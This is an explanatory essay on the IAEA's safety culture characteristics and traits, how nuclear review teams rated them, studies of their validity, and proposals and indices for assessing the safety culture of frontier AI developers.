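# The IAEA's five characteristics of safety culture as a model for AI labs

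## The five characteristics, their origin and their revision

Safety culture is the set of shared values, attitudes and behaviour that determine how much weight an organization gives to safety. The term comes from nuclear power. In 2006 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international safety standards for nuclear energy, described a strong safety culture by five characteristics: the organization clearly recognizes safety as a value, has clear leadership for safety, makes clear who is accountable for it, builds it into every activity, and keeps improving it through learning. The agency wrote them for organizations whose work carries radiation risks. They now attract interest as a model for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

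The IAEA's standards have three tiers, according to its *The Management System for Nuclear Installations* (2009). Safety Fundamentals state the principles. Safety Requirements state what organizations must do, using the word "shall". Safety Guides recommend ways to meet the requirements, using the word "should", but an operator may choose another method that achieves at least the same level of safety. The five characteristics appear in Safety Guides, so they are recommendations, though a country's regulator can make them binding.

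### From Chernobyl to the 2006 guide

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the IAEA, developed the concept of safety culture after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, according to the IAEA's *SCART Guidelines* (2008), the manual for a former service that reviewed safety culture at nuclear plants. In her slides, Monica Haage of the IAEA traces the term to the group's first report, INSAG-1 (1986), and the definition to INSAG-4 (1991).

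INSAG defined safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures safety issues at a nuclear plant get, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance". Taken literally, this definition covers only good cultures, so a plant that neglects its hazards has no safety culture rather than a bad one. The IAEA's 2009 guide uses the term in this sense and in a broader one. In one paragraph, safety culture is the type of organizational culture that puts safety first. In another, every organization has a safety culture of some form, shaped partly by its own history and the national culture. Assessors need the broader sense because a safety culture can improve or decline only if it varies in degree. This is why the agency usually refers to a "strong" safety culture.

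Safety culture took some time to enter the IAEA's standards. In 2002 the agency's Director General told the countries that had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety that it was "not enough simply to have a structure" of laws and regulators, a remark that opens the IAEA's 2008 guidelines. In 2006 the agency added safety culture to its requirements for management systems, meaning the policies, processes and responsibilities through which an organization runs its work. The system had to put safety above all other demands and promote a strong safety culture.

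The IAEA's Safety Guide *Application of the Management System for Facilities and Activities* (GS-G-3.1, 2006) recommended ways of doing so and set out the five characteristics and their 37 attributes. An attribute is a short description of a practice or attitude that belongs to a strong safety culture. In 2009, GS-G-3.5 elaborated the framework for nuclear installations (power plants, other reactors and fuel cycle facilities), with advice on each characteristic and an appendix of activities that could demonstrate the attributes. The IAEA intended the framework to help people in an organization agree on what safety culture involves, and to help the organization or outsiders evaluate its strengths and weaknesses.

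### What each characteristic asks for

Safety as a clearly recognized value is mainly a matter of decisions, which the IAEA calls "values in action". Managers should consider safety when they set goals and plans, then allocate money and people according to their declared priorities. This characteristic has six attributes. One is that safety is a primary consideration in the allocation of resources, which an outsider can check against a budget. Another is that individuals are convinced that "safety and production go hand in hand", which is much harder to check, and managers cannot order people to believe it. The suggested activities therefore address this belief indirectly. Managers should take care to explain any decision that may seem to put production above safety. They should also revisit key safety decisions from time to time and challenge old assumptions in light of new information.

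Leadership for safety has the longest list, with ten attributes. A leader, in the agency's sense, is anyone who influences how others think and behave, so the word covers more people than the managers on an organization chart. Senior managers should be the leading advocates of safety in word and deed, because staff tend to copy the conduct they see. Among the attributes are that management ensures there are enough competent people, that it seeks the active involvement of individuals in improving safety, and that relationships between managers and individuals rest on trust. The most concrete activity is a habit with its own slogan, "walk, look, listen and fix": managers go round the installation in person, watch the work, hear what people tell them and step in vigorously where they find a safety problem. They should also look for dissenting views, and if they decide not to act on a concern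 they should explain why. The IAEA sets a limit to all this: "Leaders cannot completely control safety culture, but they may influence it." (The 2009 appendix letters nine leadership attributes instead of ten, and 36 in all, because the ability to resolve conflicts has become an activity under open communication. The IAEA's 2008 list keeps it separate.)

For accountability, the IAEA says managers should define the authority and decision-making powers of every position. Each person should know what to accomplish, by when, and how to recognize a good result, and should tell a supervisor if the task proves impossible. The IAEA also wants the operator and the regulatory body to be independent of each other and to work together constructively, and it notes that managers' behaviour towards the regulator shows staff how much the rules matter. One of the five attributes of this characteristic is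 that the relationship with the regulator leaves accountability for safety with the licensee, the organization that holds the operating licence. Others are a high level of compliance with regulations and procedures, and "ownership" of safety at every level. One activity the IAEA suggests is to make clear, if possible, who is accountable for an operational decision before anyone carries it out. It adds that accountability should not become a way to apportion blame.

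The 2009 guide has only one sentence of advice on integrating safety into all activities, which is that an organization's culture encompasses everything it does, so a strong safety culture should show in all of it. The nine attributes give more detail. They include trust throughout the organization, good documentation and procedures, and good working conditions with regard to time pressure, workload and stress. The attribute on working conditions has some of the most practical activities in the appendix. Planners should avoid scheduling safety-critical tasks at night, and the organization should record overtime, follow the trend and act on it. The IAEA lists no activities for trust, or for the attribute that all types of safety and security receive consideration, so an assessor has to work out what would count as evidence.

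The last characteristic concerns learning, which the IAEA sees as the remedy for complacency because complacency often precedes serious decline. Management should expect people to look for improvements and should value operating experience, the record of events at the organization's own plant and at others. Training in safety culture should recur and include senior managers. The seven attributes include a questioning attitude at all levels, open reporting of deviations and errors, and safety performance indicators that the organization tracks and acts on. To demonstrate open reporting, the organization should offer several ways to report problems, including near misses, and recognize people who use them. The IAEA also warns against tracking too narrow a set of indicators and says that the attitude that "it couldn't happen here" should be absent.

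The five characteristics overlap. Trust appears under both leadership and integration, and a manager who punishes someone for reporting bad news fails on both leadership and learning. This overlap does little harm when the framework is used for discussion, but it matters more when someone scores each characteristic separately.

### Slow change and early signs of decline

The IAEA recommends that an organization seeking a stronger safety culture first describe the culture it wants, then assess the one it has, and then identify the gaps and their root causes. It should change only the elements of its existing culture that stand in the way of its goals. There are no standard solutions, and the agency advises against launching major initiatives too early, because people who become too anxious about learning new things will resist them. A profound change "might take several years", so a company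 that adopts the five characteristics as policy has only started, and an assessment soon afterwards may find little change beyond new vocabulary.

Decline also takes time, and here the delay is useful. Weaknesses in safety culture often develop well before an accident or other significant event, so managers who notice the signs can still correct course. The IAEA lists 19 symptoms, which it took from a root cause analysis of past failures in the management of safety. Five of them are:

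- The backlog of corrective actions grows, with more of them past their target date and by longer periods.
- Staff have to raise a safety concern repeatedly before anyone acts on it, or managers ignore it.
- The people or units that conduct assessments have low status, and others disregard their findings.
- Managers treat problems as technical challenges for engineers alone, and overlook human performance.
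- The organization drifts into isolation and measures its safety practices only against itself.

Several of the symptoms are easier to observe than the attributes. Anyone with access to the records can count overdue corrective actions, whereas assessing a "questioning attitude" requires interviews and judgement. But the list of symptoms comes from organizations that failed, and studying failures alone doesn't show how often sound plants also have growing backlogs. The symptoms are therefore better used as reasons to investigate further than as proof of decline.

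### The ten traits of 2020

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), the American industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also had their own safety culture frameworks. WANO's definition includes a collective commitment by leaders and individuals "to emphasize safety over competing goals", which is close to INSAG's overriding priority. But WANO's guidance had a different structure from the IAEA's, and an operator that answered to several bodies had to satisfy several lists that meant much the same thing. The IAEA published *A Harmonized Safety Culture Model* (2020) in response.

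The work began in 2011 and 2012, when the agency, the three American and international bodies and other regulators agreed to bring their models closer together. That effort did not address some problems with the existing guidance, which concentrated on nuclear power plants, relied on Western ideas of safety culture and was hard to translate. The IAEA had noticed the translation problem in its own reviews, and advised that only people with a deep knowledge of safety culture should translate the attributes. In 2016, participants from a wider range of countries and facilities met in workshops, where they also examined government frameworks from the United States, Japan and Finland. They produced a draft that October, and further workshops in 2017 addressed the needs of medicine. The IAEA credits ten people with drafting and review, including staff of the agency, of WANO's Tokyo and Moscow centres,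 of the American and Finnish regulators and of the French utility Electricité de France.

The result has ten traits, which are divided into 43 attributes. The IAEA says it closely resembles WANO's framework and includes the agency's earlier characteristics. It contains no conversion table, so the match below is based on comparing the attributes.

| Characteristic (2006) | Where most of it reappears (2020) | What gains a trait of its own |
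|---|---|---|
| Safety is a clearly recognized value | Leader Responsibility | Decision-Making |
| Leadership for safety is clear | Leader Responsibility | Communication; Respectful Work Environment |
| Accountability for safety is clear | Individual Responsibility; Leader Responsibility | Individual Responsibility |
| Safety is integrated into all activities | Work Planning; Respectful Work Environment | Work Planning |
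| Safety is learning driven | Continuous Learning | Questioning Attitude; Problem Identification and Resolution; Raising Concerns |

Two of the changes do more than rearrange the material. The 2006 attributes list decision making as one of several areas that should reflect the priority of safety. As a trait, it has its own expectations, including that people establish that an action is safe before they proceed, "rather than proceeding until proven unsafe". They also prefer the prudent choice to one that is "simply allowable".

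The guidance on raising concerns has expanded even more. In 2006, the nearest attribute was the open reporting of deviations and errors, and freedom from retribution appeared only in the 2009 examples of activities. The IAEA now describes raising concerns as a separate trait, with a policy against retaliation and at least one confidential channel independent of line management. An employee's concern may be about a decision by their own superiors that broke no rule, which a system for reporting deviations could miss.

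The new model covers some topics less fully than the old one. The attribute that leaves accountability with the licensee has no direct successor; all that remains is that communication with regulators and the public should be appropriate, professional and accurate. Time pressure, workload and stress do not appear in any of the new attributes.

The cover of the 2020 document states that it "is not an official IAEA publication". It is a working document, and the views in it do not necessarily reflect those of the agency or its member states. The IAEA also says that the model is not a checklist or a code of behaviour, and recommends that each industry adapt it to its own needs. Still, World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* reported that the agency planned to include the model in the revision of the 2006 guide and in the Independent Safety Culture Assessment, its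 newer review service.

### The successor to the 2006 guide

That revision was already due for other reasons. The 2006 guide predated the IAEA's (2016) new requirements on leadership and management for safety. *DS513*, a page by the German reactor safety organization GRS, gives further reasons, including the lessons of the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident and a lack of guidance for facilities outside the nuclear industry. DS513 is the working number of the draft, the IAEA's *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2025). By August 2025 the draft had reached Step 12 of the approval process, final editing and endorsement, and it presented the ten traits in an appendix.

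In the comment round of November 2025, Japan asked for the appendix containing the traits to become an annex, and the IAEA accepted. This lowers the standing of the traits, because under the agency's drafting rules an appendix is an integral part of a standard and an annex is not. Japan argued that the text merely explains the elements of safety culture without recommending how to implement them, and that a standard should not rely on a working document marked on its cover as not to be cited as an official publication. Much of the substance remains in the main text of the IAEA's draft, which recommends that managers encourage differing opinions, let staff raise concerns without fear of retaliation and make sure that actions are safe before they go ahead.

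Booksellers announced the finished guide, the IAEA's *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2026), for 31 May 2026. Its publication remains unconfirmed.

The status of the 2009 guide, GS-G-3.5, is clearer, although sources disagree about it. GRS's list of standards in development, *In Entwicklung befindliche Safety Standards* (2025), describes DS513 as a revision and combination of GS-G-3.1 and GS-G-3.5. But the draft itself, which is the better authority, would supersede only GS-G-3.1 and still refers readers to GS-G-3.5 for nuclear installations. Unless the final text differs, the five characteristics remain current advice for nuclear plants, in the body of a Safety Guide that also reprints their attributes. The ten traits meant to replace them are in an annex, which has lesser status.

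## How IAEA teams rate a safety culture, and whether the ratings are valid

For about ten years the IAEA also used the five characteristics to measure safety culture. Through a service called the Safety Culture Assessment Review Team (SCART), it sent teams to nuclear organizations that asked for a review, and the teams rated each of the 37 attributes. The IAEA knew it was trying to put numbers on something intangible, and much of the procedure was meant to stop one reviewer's opinion from deciding the result. It replaced the SCART guidelines in 2016.

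### From the invitation to the follow-up visit

A nuclear facility or its government requested a mission and agreed with the IAEA on who would pay. Under the IAEA's 2008 guidelines, agency staff visited the plant 6 to 12 months before the mission to tour it, explain the method to managers and settle practical matters such as interpreters. Between that visit and the mission, the plant could survey its staff with a questionnaire, the only assessment tool that might guarantee anonymity. About two months before the mission, the plant sent the reviewers documents including organization charts, safety policies and the results of earlier assessments.

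The team had an IAEA staff member as leader, a deputy, and four to six reviewers, at least two of whom had to be behavioural scientists. The reviewers could not come from the host country, though the host could propose candidates from elsewhere. The team assessed behaviour and attitudes, and left the design and operation of the plant to other services. It did not attribute good or bad results to individuals.

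The review took about two weeks, including two days of training for the team. Interviews were the main source of evidence. Each lasted up to an hour and followed a list of themes instead of a fixed set of questions, so a reviewer could pursue an unexpected answer. The team spoke to people "from the boardroom to the shop floor", and at least half of the interviewees had to come from operations or maintenance. The IAEA's sample timetable for four reviewers includes roughly 90 interviews. It puts senior managers last, so the reviewers can ask them about what other staff have said.

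Reviewers also watched people during activities such as shift changeovers, pre-job briefings and simulator training, and wrote up their notes the same day. They read most of the documents in advance and went back to them mainly to check contradictions that came up in interviews.

The IAEA considered confidentiality essential to the interviews, yet a senior member of the plant's staff took part in all the team's meetings, including the daily one where reviewers reported what they had heard. This person could clear up misunderstandings, but a technician who knew about the arrangement might well have spoken less freely.

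A smaller team of three returned after 12 to 18 months. It checked whether the staff concerned had easy access to the relevant findings and whether the plant had built the recommendations into an improvement programme. The IAEA advised waiting at least three years before another full assessment, in keeping with its view that culture changes slowly.

### How the team arrived at a rating

The team worked through the characteristics one at a time, usually three in the first week and two in the second. At the afternoon meeting the reviewers shared facts but no opinions. Each reviewer then wrote a comment on every attribute of that day's characteristic and rated it from 1 to 9, with higher ratings for stronger evidence of a good safety culture. The next morning the leader presented the median (the middle rating), the reviewers explained their reasons, and the team worked out a common view. Because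 the reviewers had rated each attribute before hearing one another's opinions, a famous or forceful colleague was less likely to sway them.

| Team median | What it indicates | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Area for improvement | One or more recommendations |
| 4–6 | No overt weakness, but no particular strength | Possibly a suggestion |
| 7–9 | Strength | Possibly a "good practice" for other plants to copy |

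If two reviewers' ratings of an attribute differed by 4 points or more, the team had to find out why. Sometimes one of them had misunderstood something, or they had seen different things at the plant. The IAEA regarded the second kind of disagreement as a chance to understand the organization better. If the team still could not agree, it postponed the decision until after the interviews with senior managers, or gathered more evidence.

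Suppose six reviewers rate the open reporting of errors at 2, 3, 3, 5, 6 and 7. The median is 4, and the gap between the highest and lowest ratings is 5, so the team must discuss it. On the median alone, the plant would get a suggestion at most, even though three reviewers saw a weakness that called for a recommendation and one saw a strength. Perhaps the first three had mostly met maintenance crews and the others had mostly met engineers, in which case the difference between the two groups matters more than the median. A single reviewer could also change the result. If the reviewer who gave a 5 had given a 3, the median would have dropped to 3 and put the attribute among the areas for improvement.

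The IAEA advised teams against averaging the ratings for a characteristic's attributes, because some attributes matter more than others and they may depend on one another. It also advised against combining all the attributes into a "safety culture index". Teams could not share the medians, even in the mission report, because readers might use them to compare plants, and SCART did not aim to rank plants. Rankings would also have been unsound because the IAEA encouraged teams to adapt the descriptions that guided their ratings to the national or regional culture, so a 6 could mean different things in different countries. A plant that expected to be ranked would also have had a motive to coach its staff before the interviews.

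The plant received a preliminary report at the final meeting and could comment on the text before the IAEA finished it, but the substance of the recommendations stayed the same. The final report went to the plant and its national regulator. The plant's country decided whether anyone else could see it, so the public could know that a mission had taken place without knowing how the plant had done.

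### The review that replaced SCART

The IAEA's *OSART Independent Safety Culture Assessment (ISCA) Guidelines* (2016) replaced the SCART manual. (OSART, the Operational Safety Review Team, is the agency's general review of how a plant runs.) The main change is the order of analysis. SCART reviewers started from the attributes and looked for evidence on each one. According to the IAEA's page on the service, *Independent Safety Culture Assessment (ISCA)*, an ISCA team first builds an "image" of the organization's culture from interviews, questionnaires, focus groups, documents and observation, then compares this image with the IAEA's characteristics and standards. A mission lasts two to three weeks on average and needs at least two safety culture experts, and a follow-up typically comes 18 to 24 months later. The page mentions no numerical ratings.

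The IAEA's guide *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) justifies such an approach on the grounds that assessments that look for faults to correct tend to make an organization defensive and capture only the "minor and shallow part of the culture". This is plausible, because a team that begins with a checklist can easily miss a habit that no attribute describes, such as engineers settling safety questions informally and never writing down the result. But an image of a culture depends heavily on the people who form it. SCART's separate ratings and its 4-point rule exposed disagreements between reviewers, and two experts who form an image together have no such check unless they add one.

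The IAEA has also taught plants to assess their own safety culture. At Laguna Verde in Mexico in 2015, senior managers attended a three-day workshop and then chose a group of staff for two weeks of training in self-assessment. The IAEA's *Cultural change for Nuclear Safety* quotes enthusiastic participants, one of whom said the training "changed the way I look into culture". The plant had not yet done its self-assessment at that point, so their enthusiasm is evidence only about the course.

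### Do the attributes form five groups?

SCART and ISCA are both based on the assumption that the characteristics describe something real in organizations. In 2013, López de Castro and four colleagues published three studies that together made up what they believed to be the first empirical test of that assumption. *Safety Culture Assessment in High Reliability Organizations* (López de Castro, 2017) reprints them.

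In the first study, 290 students with no knowledge of safety culture matched each of the 37 attributes, listed in random order, to one of the five characteristics. On average they placed 13 correctly, while guessing would give about 7. In the second study, 48 experts in organizational behaviour did the same task and averaged 17 of the 37. They did best on leadership, with 61 percent correct, and worst on accountability, with 36 percent. Only one of the 48 experts put the "questioning attitude" under learning, where the IAEA has it, and 77 percent put delegating responsibility with appropriate authority under leadership, though the IAEA lists it under accountability.

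This test is somewhat harsh. The participants saw only the names of the characteristics, without the IAEA's explanations, and the researchers avoided nuclear safety specialists, who might already have known the answers. A SCART reviewer had the official list and never needed to guess. The results are more of a problem for anyone who reads a summary, because a manager who hears that "accountability for safety is clear" will probably picture different practices from the ones the assessors examined.

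The third study bears more directly on scoring. In 2011, 468 workers at a Spanish nuclear plant rated how far each of the 37 attributes was true of their organization. López de Castro and his colleagues then tested whether the answers fell into the IAEA's five groups. A statistical model with five dimensions fitted the data well, but a model with one dimension fitted almost equally well. The models scored .986 and .985 respectively on the CFI, an index on which values above .95 indicate a good fit. The correlations among the five dimensions lay between .90 and 1, and half of them were statistically indistinguishable from 1. Workers who rated the plant highly on leadership tended to rate it highly on learning and the other characteristics too.

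The researchers concluded that one dimension represents the data better than five. Five dimensions did very slightly better on the raw indices, so the case for one is that it is simpler and the other four add almost nothing.

The questionnaire itself may have produced this result. The workers knew that the plant would use it to learn about its safety culture, and some may have given flattering answers throughout. Several attributes also combine two or three claims in one statement, which makes them poor survey items. To check for a general response bias, the researchers added questions about trust and unclear job roles. The answers to these grouped separately from the rest, which makes it less likely that people were giving the same answer to every question. A more serious limitation is that all the data came from one plant. The study shows that workers who think well of their plant in one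 respect think well of it in others, but testing whether plants differ from each other in five separate ways would take data from many sites.

The IAEA may hold data of that kind. SCART teams visited organizations in South Africa, Spain, Mexico and elsewhere, and rated every attribute at each one. López de Castro and his colleagues urged the agency to analyse those ratings, and said they knew of no study of whether SCART was valid.

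The result both supports and challenges the IAEA's rules on scoring. It supports the agency's suspicion that the attributes depend on one another, and it undermines any chart that presents five scores as independent findings. But if the answers reflect a single general opinion, such a questionnaire can produce little more than an overall score, which the IAEA advised against. The agency's other objection still holds, because attributes that correlate in a survey may have very different effects on safety. A plant where nobody dares to report an error has a serious problem, even if excellent training raises its average score.

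### Do better scores go with safer plants?

Even a questionnaire that measures one vague thing would be useful if its scores tracked safety. To test this, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, used 2,876 survey responses collected in the summer of 2010 from 63 American nuclear sites, 97 percent of the country's operating plants. Their questions came from several sources, including the IAEA's attributes, so the study is a better test of safety culture scores in general than of the five characteristics. They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns, inspectors' findings and complaints to the regulator, in 2010 and again in 2011.

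The overall score had a statistically significant correlation with six of the measures in 2010 and seven in 2011. These correlations ranged from −.26 to −.45, so sites with higher scores tended to have fewer problems, and the score accounted for roughly 7 to 20 percent of the differences between sites. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 22 comparisons, well below the 13 found. Only three measures correlated significantly with the score in both years: unplanned shutdowns, weaknesses in identifying and resolving problems, and the chemical condition of plant systems. The rate of industrial accidents among staff did not correlate significantly with the score in either year.

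These figures are consistent with a good culture preventing problems, but also with problems lowering the culture ratings. Staff filled in the survey halfway through 2010, and people at a site that has just had two emergency shutdowns and a critical inspection may rate its culture lower as a result. The 2011 figures are less open to this objection, though a site with lasting technical trouble would tend to have low scores in one year and more shutdowns in the next. Morrow and colleagues say that their data cannot establish causation and that nobody has established a threshold between a healthy safety culture and an unhealthy one. Because severe reactor accidents are extremely rare, every measure in the study is a proxy for the outcome people care about most.

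In their results, workers' sense of their own responsibility for safety had the weakest links with performance of any part of the survey. Workers rated it an average of 6.54 out of 7, with little variation. Most people believe they personally take safety seriously. Questions about what the organization does were more informative.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation considered existing measures too weak and in 2022 commissioned a new one from the University of Manchester. Siegl, Clarke and colleagues describe it in *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)*. The questionnaire has 60 items, with shorter versions of 30 and 15, and covers senior leadership, line management, immersion (whether workers feel valued and engaged), accountability, challenge and reporting. The researchers tried it on 952 workers, revised it, then surveyed 3,480 workers at 15 of Britain's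 17 nuclear operators in April 2023. In the first survey, correlations between the questionnaire's dimensions ranged from .33 to .85, clearly lower than in the Spanish study. So it seems a survey can measure several aspects of safety culture separately if researchers write the questions for that purpose and test them.

Scores on the new inventory explained 48 percent of the variation in how workers rated their organization's safety performance, and 17 percent of the variation in how they rated their own. The 48 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same workers supplied both sets of answers, and those who like their employer will tend to rate it well on both. In a better test, the regulator asked 67 of its inspectors to rate the safety performance of the 15 organizations. Organizations that the inspectors rated high scored significantly better on the inventory than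 those they rated low, in total and on all six dimensions. When the researchers divided the organizations into three groups, the top group outscored the middle one only on senior leadership, accountability and reporting.

That is encouraging, but 15 organizations is a small sample, and the inspectors' ratings are also opinions. Siegl and colleagues left out records of accidents and incidents because these events are rare and the operators had no common standard for comparing them. An organization with a good reporting culture also records more incidents, so using those records would make it look worse.

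The British inventory also departs from the IAEA's rule against comparison. Nick Shaw, the inspector who led the project for the regulator, reports in *Development of a safety culture model and measure* (2023) that each organization received its average scores beside those of the industry, and learned whether it fell in the top or bottom quarter on each sub-dimension. He presents this as a way to find and share good practice. Comparison is easier to defend here than it would have been under SCART, because every worker answered the same questions in the same country. Organizations still have a reason to coach their staff, and would have a stronger one if a regulator or an investor began to act on the rankings.

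The evidence counts against giving an organization five separate scores. It counts much less against using the five characteristics to plan interviews, because a good list ensures that assessors ask about budgets, overtime, trust and error reporting, even if the answers don't fall into five groups. The assessors can then report on individual attributes and give their evidence for each. A survey can help them decide where to look first, but neither Morrow and colleagues nor Siegl and colleagues regard a survey as a full assessment by itself.

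## Proposals to assess the safety culture of AI developers

Researchers have begun to propose that outsiders assess the safety culture of frontier AI developers, with nuclear plants as a precedent. David Manheim's *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) is an early paper on the subject. Later proposals differ in how much they borrow from the IAEA. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) uses the agency's review missions as its model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the agency's site visits as a precedent for audits required by a treaty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws mostly on other industries, including finance and aviation, but also recommends that auditors examine culture.

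| Proposal | Who would assess | With what access | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Independent parties, with a regulator weighing the result | Not specified for AI; IAEA teams use site visits, interviews, surveys and past decisions | A weak case could stop a company from developing or releasing a model |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Accredited private bodies under public oversight | Not specified for AI; IAEA teams review documents and procedures and interview staff | Publicity; no separate penalty for a weak culture |
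| Brundage and colleagues | Independent private auditors | For a full assessment, all relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators; a summary for the public |

### What the proposals take from the IAEA

Wasil and colleagues propose that a regulator set a limit for each kind of risk and require developers to show that their activities stay below it. Their illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Most of the evidence would be technical, but a developer might also have to show good information security, a capacity to respond to emergencies and a sound safety culture. It could demonstrate its safety culture with its own evidence or with "sufficiently high scores" from independent assessors.

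Wasil and colleagues give eight examples of what an IAEA team looks at: leaders' commitment to safety, training, communication, risk management procedures, attitudes, risk reporting, employees' understanding of risks, and the allocation of resources. These cover much of the five characteristics, although the paper names neither the characteristics nor the ten traits. The main gap is accountability, since nothing on the list concerns who has the authority to make a decision or who answers for it. A company could therefore do well on all eight and still leave it unclear who can stop a release.

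The idea of a score is harder to trace to the IAEA. For details of the agency's missions, Wasil and colleagues cite its 2016 guide, which is for organizations that assess themselves. IAEA teams once rated plants under SCART, but they could not share the ratings. Wasil and colleagues don't specify a scale, a passing score, or how a regulator should combine a culture score with a limit expressed as a probability. Combining the two looks very hard, because even at American nuclear sites, culture scores were far too weakly linked to performance to support a claim about a 1-in-100,000 event.

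Scholefield and colleagues propose making the assessment of safety culture an international obligation. Any developer that used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would face audits of its models, information security and governance. The governance audit would check for adequate risk management procedures and a safety culture. They suggest that accredited private firms could audit governance because this work is less likely to require sensitive information and other high-risk industries already have established methods for it. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would handle the most sensitive model audits.

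In Scholefield and colleagues' summary of the treaty, the institutes can pause development if risks are unacceptable, but the detailed provisions place this power under model audits. A developer with a poor culture and reassuring test results would therefore seem to face only bad publicity, unless the institutes also asked for a safety case (a structured argument that risks are acceptably low) and counted culture as part of it. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could require governance audits fairly soon, without waiting for a treaty.

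Brundage and colleagues expect a proper assessment of culture to take longer and need much more access. They propose four levels of audit, each giving more confidence than the one below. At the first level, which takes a few weeks to a few months, auditors interview key staff about governance and reporting lines. The second takes months and includes interviews across several departments, so auditors can compare how people make decisions with what company policy requires. A "cross-functional safety culture assessment" appears only at the third level, where auditors stay for several years, can interview all relevant staff and have continuous access to internal communications about safety.

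They wrote in January 2026 that the third level might be feasible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon. They estimate that it would cost several million dollars a year, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit. In the near term, they recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second for the leading companies. Neither includes a full assessment of culture, though second-level interviews could still reveal signs of a bad culture, such as a habit of cutting corners.

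Assessing safety culture may require more sensitive information than governance audits are assumed to need. An auditor who wants to know how engineers handled a safety problem may have to read their messages about an unreleased model. An auditor who sees only policies and organization charts can check whether a company has a procedure for raising concerns, but will struggle to find out whether anyone dares to use it.

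Brundage and colleagues also give a reason for studying culture that the nuclear literature stresses less. Auditors rely heavily on documents that the company has written, and knowing who wrote them, and under what incentives, helps auditors decide how far to trust them. Brundage and colleagues judge culture on a scale from safety engineering that runs from "pathological" organizations, which blame people and deny problems, to "generative" ones. Auditors should check whether a company looks for "latent pathogens", or hidden weaknesses, before they cause an incident. This is close to the IAEA's characteristic of learning-driven safety. To test for it, auditors could ask for examples of problems that the company found and fixed before they did harm.

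The proposal is to repeat the culture assessment once or twice a year, much more often than the IAEA advised for SCART. AI companies change quickly, which may justify the shorter interval. But if attitudes take years to shift, two assessments six months apart are likely to differ mainly because the interviewers and interviewees were different.

### What assessors already grade

Outsiders already grade AI companies on some aspects of culture, though full audits remain a proposal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study for the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies and limits severe risks from its models. Three criteria concern culture: "tone from the top", risk culture, and speak-up culture, which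 covers whistleblowing procedures and the freedom to report non-compliance. Together they make up a tenth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total, so culture accounts for 2.5 percent of a company's total score.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on risk culture. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also develops AI models, scored highest, at 75 percent. Its framework describes "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of engineers, researchers and product managers, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs, and holding regular safety drills. These are sensible practices, and the IAEA would recognize most of them. But the framework scored only 10 percent on speak-up culture. Interviews about warning signs work only if engineers feel free to mention them.

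The 75 percent score applies to NVIDIA's written framework and doesn't establish that the company has ever held a drill, or that managers acted on what the engineers told them. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, and they warn that a company may do more or less than it has written down. A SCART team could have watched a drill and asked participants what had changed afterwards.

xAI shows how far text and conduct can diverge. It scored 58 percent on culture as a whole, second only to Anthropic's 63 percent, partly because its framework promises protection for whistleblowers. Stelling and colleagues also report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's testing and limitations, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

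Penalties could make written promises more reliable. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Such a law gives a company a reason to hold the drills it has promised, but also a reason to promise fewer, which would lower its score in an assessment based on written promises even if its culture stayed the same.

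The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies, puts more emphasis on conduct. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to a panel of seven experts, who assigned the grades. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F.

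Three of the four indicators behind these grades concern whistleblowing; the other is the company's legal structure and mandate. One of the three measures whether employees feel they can safely report concerns, based on leaders' behaviour, outside evidence and past incidents. This indicator captures differences that the policies alone would not show. Meta's whistleblowing policy scores reasonably well, but the Future of Life Institute says the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The index also covers authority, which is missing from the eight examples in *Affirmative safety*. The institute considers it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

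Still, the panel relied mainly on public information, and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. xAI did not, so its F may partly reflect its failure to respond. Evidence about reporting culture also tends to become public when something has gone wrong, so a company that completely silences its staff could have a cleaner public record than one whose staff complain to journalists. The institute says that its focus on observable practices "may undervalue" safety culture.

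The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) calls for evidence from inside the company. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, open challenges to decisions about risk, anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use, with managers acting on the reports. The surveys and the use of reporting channels are much closer to what an IAEA team would want to know than anything in a published framework. But the company gathers this evidence itself, and the code sets no passing result. Stelling and colleagues explain that signing the code is one way to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

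### Whether to require a minimum score

A required score, like the one Wasil and colleagues suggest, would make a developer answerable to the public for its safety culture. The people who bear the risks of an advanced model cannot visit the company or interview its engineers. If the assessment is private and advisory, managers can ignore it. A minimum score would let a regulator enforce the same standard on every company.

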